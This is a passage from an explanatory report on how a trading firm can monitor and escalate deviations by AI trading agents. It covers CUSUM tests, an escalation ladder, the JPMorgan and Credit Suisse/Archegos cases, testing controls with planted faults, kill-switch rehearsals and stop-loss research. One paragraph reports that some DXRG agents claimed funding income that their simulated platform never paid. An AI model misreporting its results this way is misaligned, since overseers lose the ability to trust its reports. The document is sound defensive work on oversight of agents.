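The firm can counter this by planting test cases. It might send reviewers an invented file with the wrong account value, without touching the live agent, and see whether they notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests. The tests also give reviewers immediate feedback, which they seldom get from real alarms. However, a small number of tests gives only a rough measure. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to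 81%.

Rotating reviewers between groups of agents may also help, and Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Bonuses for closing cases quickly would undermine these measures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes a maximum number of reviews per person. When the workload exceeds that limit, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

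### Whether people can keep up with agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that finance is likely to become more autonomous and to operate at greater scale and speed. She said that existing regulatory frameworks weren't written for autonomous agents, and that it is probably unrealistic to count on a person being involved in everything an agent does. She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed, and raised the possibility of market-wide safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches.

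If 40 agents each send 100 orders a day and a person spends one minute approving each order, approvals take about 67 hours a day, the work of more than eight people. One minute is hardly enough to read an order, let alone check the account value behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this kind of control the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

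In corporate finance departments, people still usually approve AI recommendations one at a time. This was the most common approach in all seven processes covered by a survey reported in FM magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* In six of them, fewer than 15% of leaders let AI act alone and had people review only the exceptions.

Breeden's objection applies to reviewing every action. A firm can instead have people set the limits, approve changes of strategy and investigate the cases that software flags, while hard limits deal with single orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly divides the work between automated policy, which handles low-risk, reversible actions, and people, who review actions that are novel, irreversible or likely to have a large impact. In the example with one measure per agent, this division replaces 4,000 approvals a day with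 about two reviews.

Under this arrangement, reviewers see only what the detector flags, so they miss any fault that it misses and may lose their familiarity with normal trading. A firm can reduce both risks by having people examine a few randomly chosen agents each week.

The other weakness is that exceptions increase with the number of agents. A firm with 400 agents would have about 18 false alarms a day on one measure, which would take 36 hours to review. Before adding agents, it would need more reviewers or a detector with fewer false alarms.

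## Escalating when a deviation persists

A reviewer who can't explain why the agent's positions have grown keeps the interim cap in place. If the cause stays unclear, the reviewer has to escalate the case to someone with more authority, and the firm should decide in advance when to do so. Wang and colleagues tie their response to a "persistent" deviation in position sizes but don't specify how long a deviation must last to count. Without a definition, the person on duty has to decide, often while the trading desk is asking to have the agent back.

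A firm can define persistence by choosing what to measure, how often to take a reading, which baseline to use, and which test the readings must meet for a deviation to count as persistent. For the example agent, the firm could measure the average position once a day at the close and compare it with the baseline from the agent's approval. A sound change of strategy may well last longer than a glitch, so persistence shows only that the change is probably real and that someone needs to explain it.

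### Three tests for persistence

The simplest test counts consecutive breaches, such as two days in a row more than two standard deviations from the baseline. One ordinary day resets the count, so an agent that alternates between normal and oversized positions never triggers escalation. Counting breaches within a window, such as three in any ten days, avoids this problem. Under both tests, all breaches count equally regardless of size, and a reading of 1.9 standard deviations counts the same as zero.

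A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the size of every reading. The firm first converts each day's value to standard deviations from the baseline:

z = (today's value − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation

It then keeps a running total for increases:

new total = max(0, old total + z − *k*)

The allowance *k* is the amount of deviation the firm ignores each day. The total never drops below zero, so a long quiet spell can't offset a later rise. The test gives an alarm when the total passes a threshold, *h*. A second total does the same for decreases.

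Suppose the example agent's average position rises by $0.05m a day from $1.0m, and the standard deviation of the daily average is $0.2m. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the total stays at zero for two days and then builds up:

| Day | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | $1.15m | $1.20m | $1.25m | $1.30m | $1.35m | $1.40m |
| z | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
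| CUSUM | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes on day 8, with gross exposure at $14m. The average doesn't exceed two standard deviations until day 9, so the test for two breaches in a row triggers on day 10. If the average then stays at $1.5m, the test for three breaches in ten days triggers on day 11.

CUSUM has a bigger advantage when growth is slower. If positions grow by 1% a day, it raises an alarm on day 23, at $1.26m, while a single reading doesn't pass two standard deviations until day 34.

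### What a CUSUM costs in false alarms

*h* and *k* determine how the firm trades speed against false alarms. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average times for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. When nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about every 465 observations. When the average has shifted by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about 10. A standard approximation confirms both figures:

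average time ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Here Δ is the shift minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. For a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the result is 10.3. For no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the result is 938, the average wait for a false alarm from one of the two totals. A formula links the one-sided and two-sided times (JMP, *Statistical Details for Average Run Length*, 2026). With two equally sensitive totals, the wait is half as long, or 469, so a firm that watches only for increases would get about half as many false alarms.

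The next table compares the tests at similar false-alarm rates, assuming daily readings are independent and normally distributed. The first row shows a test that detects single extreme readings, for comparison.

| Test | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| Two in a row beyond two | 505 | 45 |
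| Three in ten days beyond two | 473 | 30 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 | 465 | 10 |

For the firm with 40 agents, the CUSUM would produce about 22 false alarms a year on one measure, compared with 460 if every reading beyond two standard deviations raised an alarm. With *h* lowered to 4, the CUSUM would detect the shift about two days sooner but raise a false alarm about every 170 days for each agent.

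The best allowance is half the shift the firm wants to detect, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. A small allowance suits small shifts but makes a CUSUM slower to detect large ones. Even with an allowance of *k* = 0.5, the CUSUM takes 2.6 days on average to detect a jump of three standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the single-reading test, so it makes sense to run both.

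These figures assume that the firm knows the agent's true average. If the firm estimates it from 20 independent days, an error of a quarter of a standard deviation is fairly common and would lead to a false alarm about every 140 days.

### Why daily readings give extra false alarms

An agent that holds shares for weeks starts each morning with nearly the same positions as the day before. If its average position is high on Monday by chance, it will probably be high on Tuesday too. All three tests treat Tuesday's reading as new evidence, although it mostly repeats Monday's.

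Suppose the correlation between one day's reading and the next is 0.5. After a day more than two standard deviations above the baseline, the chance of another is about 18%, compared with 2.3% if the days were independent. The test for two breaches in a row would then give a false alarm roughly every 150 days instead of every 505. A CUSUM would also give more false alarms, because it adds up the correlated readings. Over ten days, the total of an unchanged agent's readings varies about 1.6 times as widely as it would if the days were independent.

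The firm can raise *h* to compensate. The thesis *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* has tables for designing a CUSUM when each reading depends partly on the one before. The firm could also set *h* by testing different values on records of the agent's normal past trading.

Another option is to predict each reading from the previous day's and test only the prediction errors. That removes the correlation but makes a real change look smaller. At a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation appears as a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations in the prediction errors, and the same CUSUM would take roughly 30 days to detect it. Using a higher threshold instead is simpler to explain to a reviewer.

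### A sample escalation ladder

Once an interim cap is in place, the readings no longer show whether the problem is getting worse. If the cap stops purchases but doesn't force sales, the average position can stay at $1.5m for days. The CUSUM then rises by 2.0 a day even though the agent has bought nothing more. After the cap is imposed, the firm should therefore escalate on missed deadlines and new events, such as orders that the cap rejects.

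This ladder is illustrative. A firm should adjust the times and limits to how quickly its agents trade and how easily it could sell their positions.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline for finding a cause | Automatic limit | Person responsible | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CUSUM above 5, or one reading beyond three standard deviations | End of the next trading day | Exposure can't rise above its level at the alarm, except for hedges | Reviewer in the risk function | Written cause, confirmed with data from outside the agent |
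| 2 | Step 1 deadline passes, or the cap rejects purchases on two days | Two more trading days | Only sales and hedges; each sale lowers the cap | Head of trading risk | As step 1, plus an approved entry in the change register if the change is to continue |
| 3 | Step 2 deadline passes, or purchases get past the cap | Five more trading days | Agent halted; a named trader manages its positions | Chief risk officer | Fault repaired and tested; agent restarts with a $10m limit |
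| 4 | Step 3 deadline passes | None | Agent loses its trading tool | Board risk committee | New risk-tier assessment and approval, as for a new agent |

If nobody finds a cause, the case reaches the board committee after eight trading days, or sooner if purchases get past the cap.

Everyone named in the table works outside the trading desk. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues divide the work among the three "lines of defence" common in banks. The business runs the agents and is responsible for their results. The risk function challenges the business and oversees the restrictions, and internal audit checks both. For this escalation ladder, internal audit would check that the limits tightened whenever a deadline passed.

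### When a deadline passes

A missed deadline should tighten the limit because the longer a deviation goes unexplained, the more likely it is to come from a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 alarms have a harmless cause and 20 come from faults. In one day, reviewers explain 72 of the harmless alarms and 8 of those that come from faults. Of the 20 alarms left, 12 come from faults. The chance that an unexplained alarm comes from a fault has risen from 20% to 60%, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

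Tightening the limit also gives the trading desk a reason to answer the reviewer's questions quickly, because under the ladder a desk that answers slowly loses its ability to buy. If the limit stayed the same, a desk content with its $15m of exposure could wait until next week to answer.

If no cause is on file by these deadlines, the case moves up, so the reviewer isn't forced to decide. A firm shouldn't count that escalation as a failure by the reviewer. MI9, by Wang and colleagues, has a much faster version for payments. In its example, a manager has 60 seconds to approve a bank transfer, and a missing approval can itself count as a violation that goes to the escalation system.

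### Who may raise a limit

While a case is open, the second person who approves a higher limit should come from the next escalation level. Keeping or lowering the limit needs no such approval, because a limit that is too low does comparatively little harm. Raising it by mistake increases the possible loss and also ends the breach on paper, which can stop people from looking for the cause. The request should state the cause, and the increase should expire on a set date unless someone approves it again.

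The same rule has to cover how the firm measures risk. A new risk model, a milder stress scenario or a reset baseline can end a breach without any change in positions. While a case is open, the firm should keep using the measure that it used to detect the breach. It can also calculate the new measure and show both to the approver.

### When the deviation returns

If the example agent goes back to normal, gets its limit back and then starts buying too much again, the new case should begin one step above the highest step reached before. The recurrence is evidence that the reviewer had the wrong cause or that the repair didn't work. Starting at step 1 each time would also let an agent spend most of its time outside its baseline without anyone senior hearing about it. For example, if each alarm takes eight days to build up and each review takes one, the agent could drift for eight days out of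 every nine.

The firm also needs a time limit for this rule, such as 60 trading days. An unchanged agent has about a 6% chance of a false alarm for increases in that time, so a few agents will start a step too high by chance.

The CUSUM can also start above zero after a release. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes this "head start" method, which sets the starting total to half of *h*, here 2.5. If the repair failed and left a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm comes after an average of 6.35 days instead of 10.4. The average time between false alarms drops only from 465 days to 430.

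Poor record-keeping can cause a repeat alarm after a release. Suppose volatility fell and the reviewer accepts the $1.5m positions, but nobody updates the register. The CUSUM still compares the positions with $1.0m and, even starting from zero, passes 5 on the third day. The firm should then correct the register and not treat the alarm as a recurrence.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Others in the market nicknamed one of these traders the London Whale. The positions grew from $51bn to $157bn in three months, and the bank lost at least $6.2bn on them.

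The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012, or about four times per trading day. Staff reported the breaches to managers, who largely ignored them or ended them by raising the limits.

One of the limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January the office's trades helped push the whole bank past its limit of $125m. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140m. By the end of the month, the office had switched to a new model that cut the office's estimated value at risk from $132m to $66m, which gave the traders room to take more risk. JPMorgan later found errors in how it had implemented the model and returned to the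 old one in May.

Any of the three persistence tests would have raised an alarm in January, but JPMorgan already had plenty of alarms. The ladder's deadlines would have mattered more, as would the rule that a new model can't close an open case. Requiring more senior approval would not by itself have prevented the temporary increase, since the request had already reached the chief executive. An approver also needs to know why the breach happened and what the positions could lose.

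### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse financed Archegos's bets on a small number of shares and lost about $5.5bn when the firm defaulted in March 2021. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board, and its findings appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

The bank had two relevant limits. The first set a $20m cap on what it might lose, at a 95% confidence level, if Archegos defaulted. By August 2020 that potential loss was just under $530m. The second capped the loss in a stress scenario at $250m. On 22 July 2020 the stress loss reached $828m, and Archegos stayed over this second limit almost every week until it defaulted.

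People at the bank knew about the breaches. Their responses included nearly every mistake that the ladder tries to prevent:

- A milder test. The business asked to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with one called "Bad Week", and the risk function agreed. Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit.
- No deadline. A new oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and decided to return to it at "a future meeting". It did so almost six months later.
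- Higher limits during a breach. In early 2021 the risk function downgraded Archegos's credit rating. It also recommended raising the $20m limit to $50m, although the bank's guidance for clients with the new rating was a maximum of $10m. The investment bank's chief risk officer signed off on the exception. The scenario limit doubled to $500m.
- A weak demand. In March 2021 the committee decided to move Archegos to stricter collateral rules, with a request for $250m as the fallback. The bank's own proposal two weeks earlier would have required about $1.3bn immediately.

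From 11 to 19 March, while Archegos was ignoring that proposal, the bank returned $2.4bn of collateral at the fund's request. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer didn't recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March, two days before the default. "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated," the bank's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters, according to Fortune (2021).

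Credit Suisse had created the committee after losing $214m on another client in March 2020, partly to improve escalation. Its members included senior executives of the investment bank, so the case had already reached people with authority. But the committee set no deadline for ending the breaches, and no limit tightened while it waited.

If the eight-day ladder had applied from 22 July 2020, the case would have reached the board's risk committee in early August, more than seven months before the default. At the start of September, Archegos held $9.5bn of positions through the bank, less than half its total the following March. But the committee might have accepted the same excuses. The bank feared losing the client, and the risk function repeated the business's arguments when it asked for exceptions.

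Staff also discounted Archegos's breaches because they had come to doubt the first limit's results for every client after the bank changed its calculation method in January 2020. They did so even though the stress scenario pointed to the same danger. If reviewers stop trusting an AI agent's alarms, the firm should keep the cap in place while it promptly repairs the detector.

According to Credit Suisse's report, the bank has since imposed strict time limits for fixing breaches. The report also recommends that the bank "treat limits as limits".

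### What carries over to AI agents

The people who respond to an AI agent's alarms can make the same mistakes as staff at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse. They may want the profits to continue, trust a reassuring new measure or assume that a committee is handling the case. The rules on deadlines, raising limits and changing measures therefore also suit AI agents.

Enforcement should be easier when the firm runs the agent itself. Credit Suisse had to ask Archegos for more collateral, and Archegos could refuse or take its business elsewhere. A trading firm can block its own agent's purchases in seconds without anyone's consent. A broker whose customers bring their own agents is closer to Credit Suisse's position, because a customer may leave if the broker restricts its agent.

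The time available for escalation varies widely. Credit Suisse had eight months from the start of the nearly continuous breaches, but Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes, before a ladder with daily readings would have reached step 1. For an agent that trades every few minutes, the firm could run the CUSUM on hourly readings, but these are likely to be even more strongly correlated than daily ones, so the CUSUM would need a higher threshold. The firm would still depend on hard limits for the fastest faults.

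Copies of an agent create a problem that neither bank had in this form. If 40 agents use the same language model and a new version makes them all buy too much, escalating each agent separately would open 40 cases at step 1. Each reviewer might see a modest deviation and release it. When several agents with the same model deviate in the same direction in one week, the firm could instead combine their cases, add up their exposure and start at step 2.

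Both banks are examples because they lost billions. The investigations don't show how many other limit breaches lasted for months and ended harmlessly, or how much profit those positions made. The two cases are good evidence that ignoring a persistent breach can be disastrous, but a firm can't use them to estimate how often this escalation ladder would stop a sound strategy.

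## Testing whether the controls save more than they cost

Interim caps, reviews and escalation all cost money, and a firm needs to know whether they earn it back. The measure has three parts:

net benefit = losses avoided − profits forgone through false alarms − cost of review

Losses avoided are the losses that faulty agents would have made without the control. Profits forgone include the trading costs of selling a position and buying it back.

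Take the firm with 40 agents and suppose, with invented figures, that five real faults occur each year. An alarm blocks further purchases for two days. If it is false, the agent gives up the gain on $1m of shares, or $400 a day. A review takes two hours at $150 an hour. Catching a fault keeps $6m of exposure from building up, and one fault in ten coincides with a 4.5% fall in prices, so each catch saves an average of:

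$6m × 4.5% × 10% = $27,000

The table compares the CUSUM with an alarm on every reading beyond two standard deviations.

| Per year | CUSUM | Every reading beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 22 | 460 |
| Faults caught, out of five | 4 | 5 |
| Losses avoided | $108,000 | $135,000 |
| Profits forgone | $17,600 | $368,000 |
| Cost of review | $7,800 | $139,500 |
| Net benefit | $82,600 | −$372,500 |

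The tighter threshold catches every fault but still loses money. The firm couldn't learn this from one year's accounts. In about two years out of three, none of the four faults that the CUSUM catches would coincide with a fall in prices, so the accounts would show a cost of $25,400 and no benefit, even though the control is worth having.

### What to log

| To estimate | The firm logs |
|---|---|
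| Losses avoided | Every blocked order, with its time, size and price, and what the asset did afterwards |
| Profits forgone | The same for alarms that turned out to be false, plus the cost of any forced sale and repurchase |
| Cost of review | Hours spent by reviewers and by the trading desk |
| Missed faults | Faults that someone found by other means, and when each began |
| What the agent would have done | The information it had, its model version, prompt and settings, and the results of uncapped copies |

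The last row is the hardest to fill in. The firm can treat each blocked order as if it had executed and track the hypothetical position for the agent's usual holding period. However, an agent may retry a rejected order, and five attempts to buy the same $200,000 of shares would count as $1m unless the firm groups them.

A better method is to run uncapped copies of the agent in simulated accounts that start with the same positions. Because a model's choices vary from run to run, the firm needs several copies and should report the range of their results.

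Barton and colleagues propose that every order carry a record of what the agent saw and which prompt and settings applied. The agent's own account of its results can't replace this record. Some of DXRG's agents reported income from funding payments that their simulated platform never made. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed although the connection reported success, so a trading firm should also log its broker's confirmations.

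The log has to include positions that are still open, because a cap can change how long an agent holds a position, and counting only closed ones would then distort the comparison. The log also has to include false alarms that happened to prevent a loss. If a cap blocks a sound purchase that would have lost money, the firm should subtract that loss from the profits it missed on other blocked trades.

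### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, the firm runs the control over old records and notes which orders the control would have blocked. This takes little work, and the firm can try many thresholds in a day.

DXRG used a replay to test automatic exit orders. When Barton and colleagues left out forced liquidations, the gain from the exits fell from 39 basis points per position to 16.6 (uncertainty range 2.1 to 30.8). The replay also showed that a plausible change, giving positions in the most volatile quarter of markets more room before their stops, would have made results worse by 68.9 basis points.

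Replaying past trades can't show how the agent would have reacted to the control, or how the resulting changes in its orders would have moved prices. A threshold can also easily fit past trades by luck, so the firm should choose it using one period and test it on a later one. Splitting the records at random would put trades from the same day in both halves, making the test too easy to pass.

### Running the control silently

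The firm can also run the control on live agents without letting it block anything, while keeping the hard limits on. The firm records each alarm and what happens afterwards. Because the agent trades as usual, nobody has to guess what it would have done, so this is the best way to estimate the profits that blocking would forgo. It also reveals practical problems such as late data.

Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely takes a long trial. Forty agents running for 60 trading days give 2,400 agent-days, in which the firm would expect about five false alarms if the rate is one every 465 agent-days. But a count of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 200 agent-days to one every 1,500, and the uncertainty is greater still if the agents react to the same market.

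The firm should repeat the exercise when it changes the model. During calm hours in the simulated market described earlier, the same freeze halted one model's agents four times as often as another's. Someone must read the alarms during the silent period, since a real fault would otherwise continue until it reached the hard limit.

### Planting faults among approved changes

Real faults may be too rare to show how many the control misses, so the firm has to create some. It can do this with copies of its agents connected to a simulated exchange. The planted set must also contain legitimate changes of strategy, because a control that blocks everything would catch every fault and get a perfect score. The most useful cases come in pairs that look alike from outside:

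| Planted fault | Legitimate change that resembles it |
|---|---|
| The account value is 50% too high, so positions grow by half | Volatility falls by a third, so positions grow by half |
| A loop sends the same order repeatedly | An approved plan splits one large purchase into many small ones |
| A bad price feed makes the agent sell a whole sector | The firm has approved an exit from that sector |
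| The agent follows a deleted strategy still in its memory | The firm has approved a return to an older strategy |

Some test faults should develop slowly, because MI9's evaluation didn't include gradual drift in position size. Alarm reviewers shouldn't know which cases are faults.

Suppose the firm plants 20 faults and 20 legitimate changes. Detector A catches 18 faults and blocks 9 legitimate changes, while Detector B catches 15 and blocks 2. The firm must then scale these results to a normal year, in which legitimate changes are much more common than faults. With 5 faults and 60 legitimate changes a year, A would miss 0.5 faults and block 27 legitimate changes, while B would miss 1.25 faults and block 6.

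A therefore blocks 21 more changes to catch 0.75 more faults. At $1,100 for each blocked change ($800 of profit and $300 of review), the break-even cost of a missed fault is:

21 × $1,100 ÷ 0.75 = $30,800

B is slightly better if a missed fault costs $27,000 on average, but A is clearly better if it costs $100,000. But with only 20 planted faults, the gap between 18 and 15 could easily be chance, so the firm should plant more before choosing.

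### Rehearsing the kill switch

A rehearsal shows whether the switch works and how long it takes. The firm opens small positions, has someone use the switch without warning the rest of the team, and records:

- the time from the decision to stop until the last order executes;
- any orders still open at each exchange;
- whether protective orders survived, if they were supposed to;
- how long the named trader took to take over the positions.

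Time matters most when software is looping. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148m a minute.

The rehearsal should involve as many orders as a busy day. DXRG's exit orders, for example, were missing because of a quota that a test with one or two positions might never have reached. A successful rehearsal is evidence that the switch can stop the agent, but the firm can't learn from it when stopping would be worthwhile.

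### DXRG's rules for reading the results

Barton and colleagues list 17 rules for research on trading agents and say that each followed a retraction or a failed claim of their own. Three of the rules matter most for testing a control.

**The day is a better unit of evidence than the trade**, because positions held on the same day share market conditions. Ignoring this made DXRG's uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow, as described earlier. With ranges that far off, a sample of 6,400 positions would hold only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones (6,400 ÷ 2.5² ≈ 1,000). A firm can instead subtract the uncapped agents' total result from the capped agents' total for each day, then analyse the daily differences. Naja and colleagues similarly resample whole days of trades.

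To measure what the interim cap saves, the firm randomly assigns otherwise identical agents to trade with or without it, keeps the hard limits on both groups, and compares the results. It also needs a second uncapped group to measure how much the results of identical groups differ by chance. At DXRG that difference was about $3,500, so an apparent saving of $2,000 between similar groups could not be distinguished from chance.

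**Checking a p-value repeatedly makes a false positive more likely.** A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the control makes no difference. One of DXRG's p-values moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data arrived. Anyone who stopped at the first figure would have reported a strong result. If a firm checks at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced dates, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, and with 20 checks it is about 25%. Choosing among many measures afterwards also makes a false positive more likely. Barton and colleagues found that one of 35 overlapping definitions gave a positive result, roughly what chance would produce. The firm should therefore fix the end date and the main measure before it starts.

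These rules make clear how slowly profits reveal the value of a control. Suppose the cap really saves $1,000 a day and the daily difference between the groups has a standard deviation of $10,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the 5% level, the firm would need:

(2.8 × $10,000 ÷ $1,000)² = 784 trading days

That is about three years, and the firm will probably have replaced the model by then. Planted faults can give an answer in weeks.

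### When stop-loss rules help

Much better data exist on investors who cut a strategy after losses. They are the closest evidence of how much a firm gives up when it stops a sound agent by mistake, though these investors were reacting to losses rather than to a change in the strategy's behaviour.

Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, analysed a rule that sells everything once losses over a set period pass a threshold. The money goes into a safe asset until the original strategy, which the investor still tracks, has a good enough period. They call the effect on expected return the stopping premium:

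stopping premium = *p* × (*r* − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of time spent out of the strategy, *r* is the safe return, and *m* is the strategy's expected return during that time. The result depends on whether past losses predict future ones.

If returns follow a random walk, a rule that stops trading after a loss doesn't save more than it costs. The strategy's expected return is the same after a loss as before, so stopping only replaces it with the safe asset's lower return. A strategy expected to beat the safe asset by 8 percentage points a year, and stopped 10% of the time, loses 0.8 percentage points of expected return a year.

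If returns have momentum, a loss makes another more likely, so stopping can raise returns. Kaminski and Lo show that for this to happen, the correlation between one period's return and the next must be at least approximately equal to the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return above the safe rate, divided by volatility) for the same period. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is about 0.29 monthly or 0.06 daily, so a monthly rule would need a correlation of about 0.29, which is high. If returns tend to reverse, stopping does more harm than under a random walk, because the investor misses the recovery.

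Their third case has a good state and a bad state, and resembles an agent that is either sound or faulty. Stopping pays if the share of stopped time that falls in the bad state is at least:

(good return − safe return) ÷ (good return − bad return)

Suppose a sound agent earns 10% a year, a faulty one loses 40% and the safe return is 2%. Halting agents after an alarm then saves money only if faults cause more than 16% of alarms (8 ÷ 50). In the example with 40 agents, faults caused 4 of the CUSUM's 26 alarms, or 15%, so a full halt of equal length after each alarm would roughly break even before the cost of review. With the tighter alarm threshold, faults caused only about 1% of alarms, so halting would lose money. This is another reason to start with a mild response.

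Kaminski and Lo also tested the rule on US stock index futures from 1993 to 2011, with losses triggering a switch into Treasury bond futures. Versions based on a few days of losses reduced returns in most settings. Some based on a month or more of losses helped, and one added 1.5 percentage points of return while cutting volatility by 5 points. Because the tests covered many settings, the best result probably overstates the rule's benefit.

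Later research mostly supports the distinction between tight and wide stops. LeCompte's *Stop-losses on Stock Positions in Depth* summarises a 2015 follow-up by Lo and Remorov, in which tight daily stops on US shares did worse than buying and holding because of trading costs and because returns tended to reverse. Wide ten-day stops matched buying and holding on a risk-adjusted basis. ACFR's *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk* reports that stops set 10% to 20% below the latest peak reduced downside risk even after trading costs, which tend to rise in falling markets.

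Varma, who runs an investment firm, reaches a more negative conclusion in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*. In nearly three decades of data on dozens of exchange-traded funds, fixed drawdown limits rarely helped. They seemed to help pairs of long and short positions, but mainly by limiting losses on trades that had no good reason to be open. Much of the benefit disappeared when there was a reason for the trade.

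That finding may explain why automatic exits helped DXRG's agents, which had no trading edge. Kaminski and Lo assume that the strategy earns more than the safe asset, so their random-walk result doesn't apply to an agent that loses money on average. Stopping such an agent should save money even if the alarm was false.

### How deep a normal drawdown can be

A drawdown limit will also stop sound agents that are merely unlucky. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how often this should happen if profits follow a random walk with a steady upward drift. Over ten years, there is a 5% chance that the drawdown in progress at the end is deeper or longer than:

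depth = 1.5 × annual volatility ÷ Sharpe ratio

length in years = 2.14 ÷ Sharpe ratio²

For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 and a volatility of 10%, these limits are 15% and just over two years. At a ratio of 0.5 there is a 5% chance that the drawdown has already lasted seven years or more. (The formula gives a longer period, but it is less accurate for low ratios over only ten years.)

*Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) confirmed these formulas by simulation and added figures for the worst drawdown within shorter periods. For strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 and 10% volatility, the median worst drawdown over one year is 7.7%, and one strategy in ten has a drawdown of at least 13.2%. A firm that halted its agents at 13.2% would stop about four out of 40 sound ones each year.

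The firm doesn't know an agent's true Sharpe ratio either. For a ratio of 1.0 measured over three years, Landolfi puts the standard error at about 0.71, so the true figure could plausibly be 0.3 or 1.7. Most trading agents have a much shorter record.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, studied the loss limits at which investment firms dismiss portfolio managers. Under standard assumptions, recovery from the largest loss at a given confidence level takes three times as long as the loss took to build up. The reason is that expected profit grows in proportion to time, while the range of luck grows with its square root. With an expected return μ, volatility σ and a multiplier *z* for the confidence level, the bad-luck result after time *t* is:

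μ*t* − *z*σ√*t*

This lower bound reaches its minimum at *t* = (*z*σ ÷ 2μ)² and returns to zero at four times that *t*. If μ and σ are both 10% a year and *z* is 1.645, which leaves a 5% chance of a worse result, the minimum is a loss of 6.8% after about eight months, and recovery takes another two years.

Real returns are often correlated from one month to the next. Bailey and López de Prado found that ignoring this can understate a hedge fund's potential loss by as much as 70%. They estimate that some funds may dismiss more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to. Momentum makes stopping more likely to pay, as Kaminski and Lo showed, but it also makes deep drawdowns more common among sound strategies. According to CAIA, a professional body for alternative investments, Bailey and López de Prado's hedge fund data from 1990 to 2013 show that correlation can shorten recovery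 to 1.6 times the length of the loss.

Selling in a crisis is particularly expensive if the market recovers. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) estimates that cutting a portfolio from 70% shares to 30% cost 25 to 30 percentage points over the next twelve months in the 2008 and COVID crises, and under 9 points in 2022, when the recovery was slower. Prices recovered in all three episodes, so these estimates don't give the average cost of selling.

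### Replacing managers after drawdowns

Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020), in *Drawdowns*, whose co-authors include the finance professor Campbell Harvey, studied the choice between keeping and replacing a manager. The version in the book *Strategic Risk Management* (2021) simulates good managers, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and bad ones with a ratio of zero. Half are of each type, and all have a volatility of 10%. After ten years, three rules that each replace 30% of the managers make these errors:

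| Rule | Replace if the result is below | Good managers replaced | Bad managers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | −3% | 7% | 47% |
| Current drawdown | −20% | 10% | 49% |
| Worst drawdown | −30% | 10% | 51% |

Even with ten years of data, a firm using any of the rules keeps about half of its bad managers. If it replaces more managers, it also loses more good ones. Using total return to choose which half of all managers to replace, the firm keeps 21% of the bad ones and dismisses 22% of the good ones.

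Total return works best here because managers never change and every month is equally informative. In the next simulation, good managers turn bad at a rate of 0.5% a month, or about 45% of them over ten years. Drawdown rules then do about as well as total return because they give more weight to recent results. This case is closer to that of an AI agent, which can get worse after a model update or a change in its memory.

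Research on fund managers also suggests that false alarms are costly. Cambridge Associates' *Investment Publications Highlights August 2017* (2017) summarises research on rules that would have dismissed managers for trailing their benchmark by 1% or 3%. Over the next two and three years, the managers the rules would have dismissed did better than those they would have kept.

Cutting a manager's allocation is a compromise between waiting and dismissal. LeCompte's *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric* gives an example from Van Hemert and colleagues' paper, in which the investor halves the allocation when the drawdown passes a threshold and restores it once the manager has recovered half the loss. This usually lowers the expected return unless the investor takes more risk elsewhere. Van Hemert and colleagues also advise allowing deeper drawdowns as a manager's record gets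 longer. In their simulations, a good manager has a 43% chance of a 20% drawdown within ten years, so a fixed limit would eventually stop many good managers.

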